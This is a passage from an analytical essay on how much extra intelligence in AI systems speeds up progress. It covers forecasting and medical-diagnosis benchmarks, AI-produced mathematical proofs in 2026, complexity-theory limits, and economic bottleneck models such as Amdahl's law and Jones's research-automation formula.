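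Another benchmark compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with them. The best, from Cassi AI, scored slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of later questions. Good Judgment, the firm that employs the superforecasters, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models have not equalled them in its work for clients, although it admits that the sample is small. The firm has an obvious interest in the answer, and it wrote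 before Metaculus had published the two near-ties of 2026.

Even a clear win for AI wouldn't show how good forecasting can get. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that one can judge forecasters only against each other, because a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. In October 2025 the superforecasters' Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.081 (lower is better), against 0.101 for the best language model at the time. Nobody knows the irreducible error on those questions. The superforecasters were practically perfect if it was 0.08, but could have halved their score if it was 0.04.

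The best evidence for a ceiling comes from market prices. On questions drawn from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, which serves as many traders' shared estimate of the probability. *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none demonstrably beat it. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that well-organised groups of people are hard to improve on. But a forecaster can be better than the market by too little for a test to detect. Anyone who knows better than the market can also make money by trading until the price reflects what they know, so prices will tend to improve as AI forecasters do.

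AI has a clearer lead over professionals in finance. The journalist Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a system from the startup Samaya beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result this good would happen about once in 80,000 attempts. The result may still exaggerate how far human experts fall short. Companies like to beat expectations, and analysts often follow their cautious guidance, so the published estimates may not be the best that analysts could produce. A simple rule that raised every estimate slightly might also win most of the time.

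The forecasting results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI has matched the best human teams but has not meaningfully outperformed them on geopolitical questions. The prediction is also imprecise, because they left open how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as overconfidence. Most of the tests used short questions about whether something would happen by a certain date. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how well AI does on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments often need to answer such questions before they act.

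### Diagnosing difficult cases

A recent study found a very large gap between an AI system and physicians in diagnosis, even though the uncertainty in medicine is supposed to keep experts and machines close together. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes the experiment, published in Science, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, and the physicians, who could use reference materials, did so 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

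The physicians fell short of the best possible performance, at least as generalists working alone. The gap can't be irreducible error, because they could have asked for the same information as the system. Part of it probably reflects the system's broader knowledge rather than better reasoning, since no generalist has seen many cases of every rare disease. A hospital would normally send such a patient to specialists, and the experiment doesn't show how the system would compare with a team of them.

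Cases from a medical journal are also a poor way to find the ceiling on performance. Journals mostly publish difficult cases that doctors eventually solved, so nearly every case had enough evidence for somebody to reach the answer. The best possible score is therefore close to 100%, and even the AI system was well short of it. Many real patients have illnesses that nobody ever identifies, because the decisive test doesn't exist or the symptoms disappear before anyone can investigate them. Irreducible error would matter much more for those patients, and a study that could grade only solved cases would leave them out.

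## How large are the gains where thinking is the whole task?

Mathematics and theoretical computer science (the study of what algorithms can and cannot do) need almost no experiments, materials or official permission, so they are the clearest test of what extra intelligence adds. Some writers predicted on theoretical grounds that it would add little. In 2026, AI systems produced enough new mathematics to test that prediction.

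### The argument from chess and complexity

The computer scientist Edward Felten made one version of the argument for diminishing returns in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He noted that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but nobody had become ten billion times happier. His main example was chess programs. For more than 30 years, their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially, but their Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in almost a straight line.

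The straight line partly reflects how Elo ratings work. A player whose rating is d points higher than an opponent's can expect to win this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Elo lead | Expected share of points | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |

Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily improves its odds exponentially. Its share of the game points against a fixed opponent rises quickly and then flattens just below 100%. The same games can therefore show steady, accelerating or diminishing returns, depending on whether the measure is rating, odds or share of points, though Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill. The games show how much skill extra computing produces, but they don't measure what that skill is worth.

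A broader argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If an exact answer requires checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices, it takes 2^n steps, and a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Ramez Naam, the software engineer whom Vinding quotes, applied this to chemistry. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet they still struggle to simulate molecules, because the work grows much faster than the molecule does. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, similarly argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can make headway on them won't run out of work for now.

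*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, says the argument has to assume that most tasks that matter are of the hard kind, and that nobody can solve more than small cases of them. It also has to assume that the best solver can manage only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gains only slightly more by doing so, and never builds those small gains into a large advantage. Finally, it has to assume that even large numbers of AI systems would not achieve much together. Gwern thinks nearly all of these assumptions are doubtful or false.

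### Why hard problems often have good answers

Complexity theorems usually describe the worst case, and real problems are seldom the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method is fast on every map, but researchers have found the shortest route for a map with 85,900 cities. Naam listed some kinds of protein folding among the exponentially difficult problems, but AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of proteins because it only has to work on those that resemble natural ones.

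An approximate answer is also often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one, or about half a kilometre in every thousand. This shows that a hard problem need not defeat an intelligent planner, but it also gives some support to the case for diminishing returns, because a delivery company whose routes are already that close to perfect has almost nothing to gain from a superintelligent route planner.

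People can also change the problem. A robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around a warehouse, but it does fine once somebody puts barcodes on the floor. Easy cases and approximate answers don't help an attacker break encryption, because its designers deliberately choose problems whose typical cases are hard, and an almost correct key opens nothing. But Gwern points out that spies usually get around the mathematics by intercepting computers in the post and planting hardware in them, or by stealing the keys.

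Gwern's last main reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. With both at their peak ratings, the chess program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. This effect matters a good deal in war or business but little in mathematics, where a theorem's truth doesn't depend on who proves it first.

The most famous question in complexity theory, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts believe the answer is no. In a passage Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that such a limit would apply to brains as much as to computers, so we can't infer from it how far a machine might get ahead of people.

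Genewein and colleagues list complexity among several limits that would bind any superintelligence. Physics restricts how fast signals can travel and how much energy computing requires, experiments and building take time, and measurements are never perfectly precise. Logic also sets limits. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain broad kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, though people can still solve particular equations. Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do some specific thing, such as cure ageing. Theory therefore leaves a lot of room above the human level but doesn't show how much of it a better mind could use.

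### What AI systems solved in 2026

In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra had solved ten open research problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for an existing model. That figure excludes failed attempts, and the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the company had succeeded with at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it tried. The newsletter also noted that AI systems had solved only 3 of the 50 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark.

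OpenAI's solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. It showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution took 10,000 agents 88 hours to find, a total of 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 math problems and in October released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and another 14 needed repairs, which is normal for research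 at this level.

One of these manuscripts reports progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to a known estimate. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros lies beyond a fixed distance from the line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing region.

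Six weeks later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. On the day he announced the proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

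djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen within six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a rough yardstick from before the AI results. Notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them were still open a century after somebody proposed them. At that rate, one would expect about 0.35 of 100 problems to fall in six months, so the actual number was roughly 90 times as high. The two lists contain different problems and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would remove a gap of that size.

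In late November, Yam News reported that four of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, were still at least partly unsolved: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of a problem about quantum fields. Experts disagree about how long P versus NP will stay unsolved. Aaronson wrote on his blog in November that he felt a proof was not far off, while Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), saw no good approach and did not expect a proof in his lifetime.

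### Great discoveries with little practical use

A result can transform a field without helping anyone do anything faster. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers on a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and experts widely believed that no method could reduce the exponent 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted this with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. The new exponent is 1.9992, so the speed-up is

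n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a list of a billion numbers, that is a speed-up by a factor of about 1.017. This ignores constant factors, which reflect how much work each step takes and could easily make the new method slower in practice. The method would become twice as fast only at a list length of about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The same paper reduces the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995, which is an even smaller speed-up.

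The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is a more extreme case. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions, each with three parts. According to the hypothesis, the time needed must grow like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of values to choose. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like

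n × log log n / √(log n)

This grows only slightly more slowly than n. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every possibility until there are 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could ever store. The website Big O Speedrun lists a new bound for multiplying whole numbers that lowers the power of a logarithm by about 1.6 × 10^(−55).

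Theorists still had good reason to care. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) explains that 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so a faster method for one gives a faster method for all. Researchers had also used the exponential time hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments no longer hold. The blog's co-author Bill Gasarch suggests that theorists could replace the 3SUM hypothesis with a weaker one, such as that no method can beat an exponent of 1.5. If that is true, later work could improve on the tiny gain AI has found, but could not get the exponent below 1.5.

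Companies use linear programming every day to find the best plan, such as the cheapest mix of crude oils for a refinery, when costs and limits add up in simple proportion. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) describes two results from OpenAI that settle what she calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming. Earlier methods were already guaranteed to be reasonably fast, but the guaranteed number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the input numbers had. The new algorithm removes that dependence.

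Many companies use the simplex method, which treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and walks along its edges from corner to corner to the best one. Theorists have long known that some versions can take an enormous number of steps. Gwern cites the method as one that looks bad in theory but works well in practice. OpenAI's second result shows that on some solids even the shortest walk between two corners is extremely long, so no version of the method can be fast on every problem. Neither result will affect refineries unless the new algorithm is also faster on ordinary problems, which a proof about the worst case can't show.

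Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but he thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics helps the rest of science. He expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 cases, some of what they did with those ideas would have practical value. This is plausible, since number theory looked useless for centuries before it became the basis of much encryption, but nobody can yet say which of the results, if any, will prove useful or when.

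AI has already been more useful on more modest intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues mention one AI system that improved circuits in chips that went into production, and another that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Each flaw put computers at risk, though none was as deep a problem as the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians chose the problems behind the famous proofs for their depth, and a human proof of the 3SUM result would have been no more useful to an engineer. The small practical value of these proofs is therefore weak evidence of diminishing returns to intelligence.

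### Better thinking or more of it?

The 2026 results could owe less to better thinking than to the other advantages of machines. The Navier–Stokes agents did a century of work in less than four days, and a team of ordinary mathematicians might also achieve a lot in a century. The number of agents explains much less of the October release. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most of those results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, which is too little to run 10,000 agents on each problem. One exception was the near-Riemann result, which OpenAI did not produce with its standard procedure.

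The best evidence for high returns to intelligence comes from comparing AI models with each other. By mid-2025, models were already fast, their developers could run thousands of copies, and Lean could check their proofs. Those models were solving contest problems for teenagers, while their successors were solving problems that had defeated professionals for decades. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because developers also used more computing power on the later models and tried them on far more problems. But speed, copying and checking can't explain most of the improvement, because all three were available throughout. A steep rise like this is what we would expect from Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic for proofs with hundreds of steps.

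Some of the improvement may come from breadth of knowledge. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The 3SUM proof likewise modifies an older method for multiplying tables of numbers, then uses connections between problems that researchers had already established. No person knows every branch of mathematics well enough to try each tool on each problem. Such breadth is mostly knowledge, not intelligence, by Chollet's definition, but the extra success would raise Legg and Hutter's score whatever its source.

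Mistakes are also unusually easy to catch in mathematics. Fortune (2026) reports that when an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July, others had verified the result by the next morning. Counterexamples are especially easy to check, because a single case is enough to refute a general claim. But they made up only 21% of the October results. djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below the share among human solutions over the past decade. AI systems are therefore doing more than searching for counterexamples.

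General proofs can be checked too, however, which makes all of mathematics a favourable case. A model that makes progress on one problem in eleven is extremely valuable if people can easily discard its failures, whereas a doctor who was right about one patient in eleven would be dangerous, because it could take months to find out which one. Developers can also train a model on proofs that a computer marks as right or wrong, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. Results in mathematics are therefore a poor guide to fields where good answers are hard to recognise, even if those fields also need no equipment.

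The machine's thinking can't always be separated from the human's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search for the Riemann proof in a simpler setting and steered it from there, but says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, declined to credit AI with one solution because an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the two contributions. Results from a single prompt are better evidence about the models themselves.

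A large gain from this increase in intelligence also does not guarantee an equally large gain from the next. Mathematicians had already solved most of the problems within their reach, so many of the famous ones that were left may have been just beyond it. If so, a somewhat better reasoner would solve many of them quickly, and a still better one might bring fewer new ones within reach. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress could be slightly too hard for it or vastly too hard. The rate of solving famous problems will fall in any case, because at 32 every six months the other 68 would run out in little more than a year.

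If the aim is for people to understand mathematics, producing proofs is only part of the task. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of the exponential time hypothesis within days of OpenAI's, so other researchers could learn the idea quickly. The Riemann proof has been much harder to simplify. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 50 pages a day, a mathematician would need almost 14 years to read it. Until somebody finds a shorter explanation, people will know that the hypothesis is true but not why, and the practical benefits Aaronson expects from understanding such proofs will be delayed unless AI systems can use the ideas themselves.

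## How far can intelligence speed up work that also needs other inputs?

Mathematicians need little besides ideas, but a chemist also has to run experiments, and faster thinking doesn't make a reaction finish sooner. The simplest rule for such mixed work comes from computer design. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can divide among themselves. Amdahl's law applies to any job with one part that gets faster and another that doesn't:

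speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a chemist's project takes 100 days, 60 for thinking and 40 for experiments. If an AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the thinking takes 6 days and the project takes 46, which is 2.2 times as fast and saves 54 days. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast brings the total down to 40.6 days. Beyond the first tenfold speedup, faster thinking can save at most six more days, because the experiments still take 40.

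| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Speeding up thinking from ten times to a hundred times its original pace barely shortens a job that is half thinking, but it lets a job that is 99% thinking be finished more than five times as fast.

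Amdahl's law treats the amounts of thinking and experimenting as fixed. In practice, a chemist who thinks harder can often get by with fewer experiments. Some economic models allow for this substitution.

### Complements and substitutes

A bus company with 50 buses and 50 drivers gains nothing from a 51st bus unless it also hires a driver. Buses and drivers are complements, while diesel and electric buses are substitutes because either can do the other's job. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one replaces the other. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If the elasticity is 0.6, firms use about 6% more machinery per worker, and if it is 2, about 20% more. Economists call inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

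Kording and Marinescu apply this idea to the whole economy. They divide work into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, which covers everything that people or machines could do remotely. Surgery counts as physical, however much thought it takes, because somebody has to be in the room. Total output, Y, combines the two parts:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ, between 0 and 1, reflects how important the physical part is. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so the two parts are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if ρ is between 0 and 1.

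Suppose τ is 0.5, P stays at 1 and ρ is −1. Raising a number to the power −1 means dividing 1 by it, so the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/I)

This is Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. As I grows, 0.5/I shrinks towards zero but the other 0.5 stays, so output approaches 2 and never passes it. If ρ is 0.5 instead, the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5√I)²

and output has no limit.

| Intelligence (I) | Output if ρ = −1 (complements) | Output if ρ = 0.5 (substitutes) |
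|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | about 250,000 |

Setting P to zero makes it easier to judge which value of ρ is realistic. With ρ at −1, an economy with no physical inputs produces nothing. With ρ at 0.5, it produces a quarter of I. The second result makes no sense for cars, which need steel, rubber and energy however clever their designers are. It is reasonable for some services, such as a video call that replaces a business trip. A single elasticity for the whole economy has to average over both cases.

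### How high is the ceiling?

Kording and Marinescu call the levelling-off "intelligence saturation" and think it likely, but they acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence replaces physical inputs. They use an elasticity of 0.6, the middle of the 0.5 to 0.7 range that Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated for capital and labour in US manufacturing in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. Kording and Marinescu reason that capital resembles the physical part and labour the intelligence part.

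The analogy is loose, since factory workers lift and weld as well as think, and factory equipment includes computers. The borrowed elasticity also varies between countries. In an earlier, 2014 version of their paper, Oberfield and Raval found that it was substantially higher in less-developed countries. They estimated it from existing factories, none of which had a million times as much of one input as another. Kording and Marinescu's formula assumes that the elasticity would stay the same at such extreme ratios.

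The height of the ceiling is even less certain than its existence. If P and I both start at 1, infinite intelligence multiplies output by τ^(1/ρ). An elasticity of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.67, and Kording and Marinescu's main scenario sets τ at 0.2, so the ceiling is about 11 times the starting output. They chose that τ to illustrate a path on which wages rise and then fall, and did not measure it. They also try values of 0.35 and 0.1 for τ, which put the ceiling at about 5 times and 32 times. If τ stays at 0.2 and ρ varies over the range they consider, from −1 to −0.1, the ceiling ranges from 5 times to almost 10 million times. Output eventually levels off in all of these cases, but the highest ceilings leave room for enormous growth, so intelligence and physical inputs can be complements even if superintelligence would add a great deal.

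The ceiling also rises in proportion to P, which can grow. As machines take over intelligence tasks, people can move into physical work. In Kording and Marinescu's main scenario, about 30% of workers do physical work. By their formula for the physical part, P would rise by about 70% if all the other workers moved into physical work and the amount of equipment stayed the same. Equipment also accumulates, although slowly compared with AI. Kording and Marinescu report that US capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and that the price of a given AI task was halving about every six months.

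It is harder to decide where to count a better invention. Suppose an AI designs a furnace that makes twice as much steel from the same materials and labour. A fuller version of Kording and Marinescu's formula multiplies P by a number for how productive physical inputs are, but they hold that number at 1 throughout. If the furnace raises that number, intelligence has raised the limit that physical inputs place on what it can achieve. Their result therefore applies to making the best use of existing equipment and doesn't cover how much research could improve that equipment.

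### When weak links set the average

Research involves many tasks, and success at one is often useless without the others. To develop a cancer drug, for example, scientists must find a harmful mutation, work out the shape of the protein involved, design a compound that blocks it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models the speed of progress as an average of how much gets done at each task. A number called θ determines the kind of average, which heavily affects the result.

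| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 100 | Average of 1 and infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic (the usual one) | 50.5 | Infinite |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | Infinite |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | The smallest value | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic average of 1 and 100 is 1 divided by the average of 1/1 and 1/100. That average is 0.505, so the harmonic average is about 1.98, and the large number barely affects it. A lower θ means stronger bottlenecks, so θ plays the same role as ρ in Kording and Marinescu's formula.

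*AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares exams with rockets to explain why high test scores don't guarantee that an AI can complete a research project. An exam score is an arithmetic average, so a student who gets 98% of the answers right does very well, but a rocket may explode if 2% of its parts fail.

His model also depends on the automation share, which is the fraction of research tasks that machines do, and on the machines' average productivity at those tasks. "Machines" here includes telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress.

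In the United States and other rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending goes on labour, so Jones usually assumes that machines get the remaining third. With θ at −1, a small improvement in the machines then speeds up progress by about a third as much. If they become 10% more productive, for instance, research goes about 3% faster. This is a numerical answer to the question that Amodei raised about the "marginal returns to intelligence". The returns also diminish. Machines ten times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines a hundred times as productive make it twice as fast. Infinitely productive machines reach a limit of

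(1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25

The laboratory's progress can speed up by at most a factor of 2.25, while Amdahl's law would give a limit of 1.5 for a job that is one-third machine work. The laboratory gains in two ways. The machine tasks no longer lower the average, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. They also no longer cost anything, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the human tasks instead of two-thirds of it, which gives another factor of 1.5.

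Even the limit of 2.25 is too high if AI does only some of the machine tasks, because more reasoning doesn't make other equipment, such as an existing particle accelerator, run faster. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them while the rest of the equipment stays the same, the limit falls to (1 − 1/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

A rise of 44% would matter a great deal if it lasted, even if it sounds disappointing for infinite productivity. Jones gives the example of productivity growing by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%. After 150 years, an economy would be about 47 times as productive at the faster rate and about 15 times as productive at the slower one. The model gives only the initial speed-up, though, and some of it would fade if ideas become harder to find.

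### Breadth and brilliance

Jones's limits so far are for AI that improves only at tasks machines already do. They rise steeply if AI also takes over tasks from human researchers. If people keep a fraction h of the tasks they do now, the limit for infinitely productive machines is 2.25/h². That limit is 4 if AI takes over 25% of the human tasks (h = 0.75) and 225 if it takes over 90% (h = 0.1).

The next table uses Jones's formula to show what happens when productivity is finite. It assumes that θ is −1, that machines account for a third of spending, and that they already do half of all research tasks.

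| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Progress with machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Once machines are good, extending them to more tasks usually speeds up progress more than making them better at the tasks they already do. Suppose machines are ten times as productive as now and AI has taken over half of the human tasks, so that progress is 4.1 times as fast. Making the machines another ten times as productive would raise that to 6.8 times, while extending them to 90% of the human tasks at their existing productivity would raise it to 14 times.

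Improving how a task is done helps only while the task is slow. Once machines do their share of the work almost instantly and almost for free, improving them further saves very little. Automating a human task removes one of the remaining delays and frees the people who were doing it to work on the tasks that still need them. Both effects depend on h, which is why the formula squares it.

Very large gains require machines to take over more tasks and also become more productive. If machines no better than today's took over every task, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Infinitely productive machines that took over no new tasks would produce the same speedup.

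Jones uses the table's logic to work out when AI would be "transformative", which he defines as increasing the rate of progress tenfold, roughly comparable to the rise in economic growth that came with the Industrial Revolution. With θ at −1, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to reach that threshold, however intelligent it was. A data centre full of geniuses would fall short in any field where researchers have to do most of their tasks in the physical world.

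The larger figures in the table are probably too high for another reason. The formula assumes that the machines' average advantage stays the same as they take over more tasks, but a laboratory would first hand over the tasks that suit machines best. Machines would barely beat people at the last few tasks, and under a harmonic average those small advantages would limit the overall speedup.

Mathematics fits the general pattern. An AI did nearly all the work on most of OpenAI's October results, and the number of solved problems rose enormously. Jones says in his talk he expects AI's largest effects in work that already happens entirely on computers, such as designing algorithms. But mathematics is only a loose test of the model, because nobody measured the field's automation share or θ beforehand.

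Measuring them is possible in principle. Jones suggests starting with benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that people can grade separately. In 2025, the best AI system completed 21% of these tasks, though that figure is now out of date. A similar list for drug development would have to include laboratory and hospital work.

### Bottlenecks in the rest of the economy

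Faster research in a few fields might do little for the economy as a whole. In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how industries that improve slowly come to dominate an economy, a pattern now called Baumol's cost disease. Jones illustrates it with farms and restaurants. A combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, but a restaurant serves dinner much as it did 50 years ago. Corn has become so cheap that people spend little of their income on it. Meals out have become relatively expensive because restaurants have to pay wages that compete with those in more productive industries.

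Imagine an economy that produces only bread and haircuts, in which a loaf and a haircut each take an hour of work and people always want equal numbers of both. If bakers become ten times as productive, a loaf and a haircut together take 1.1 hours instead of 2, so the economy is 1.8 times as productive. Bread now takes up only 9% of working time, so a second tenfold improvement in baking adds only 9% to productivity. Even if bread took no work at all, the economy would produce only twice its original output.

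This leads to what Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back progress within each field of research, and slow fields hold back the whole economy. Suppose research made half of what people buy 100 times as easy to produce and the other half twice as easy. If people kept buying the same mix, they could have only 3.9 times as much as before. Health is similar, because a person cured of heart disease can still die of cancer or dementia.

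Unlike a harvester, AI may be able to improve the slow industries. Many of these are services, and Jones points out that AI could help with medical diagnosis, legal documents and driving. If so, it could relieve some of the shortages that earlier machines did not. Haircuts would still take about as long, but a modern economy spends far more on health care, education and administration.

### Evidence from people and existing machines

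All of Jones's headline figures use a θ of −1, and they are very sensitive to it. If AI took over 90% of the human tasks and machines became infinitely productive, the limit would be 58 with θ at −2, 225 at −1, and 3,375 at −1/2.

The estimate comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They compared teams with different members to estimate how individual contributions combine into a result. θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median field. This is good evidence that a weaker colleague holds back a stronger one. But Jones notes that the study varied the people and not the machines, so it doesn't directly show how much slow experiments would hold back brilliant analysis.

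Jones also notes that statistical software can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. In his talk, he says that over about 50 years the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 10^17, while average productivity in the economy has only tripled. Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s.

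These examples are strong evidence that a huge improvement at one task can leave the whole almost unchanged, but much weaker evidence about intelligence. A calculation is an input, like a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and until recently computers couldn't use their calculations to write a legal brief or suggest a hypothesis. In Jones's terms, the machines became vastly more productive, but their automation share stayed small. History therefore has many examples of the top row of his table and hardly any of the bottom row.

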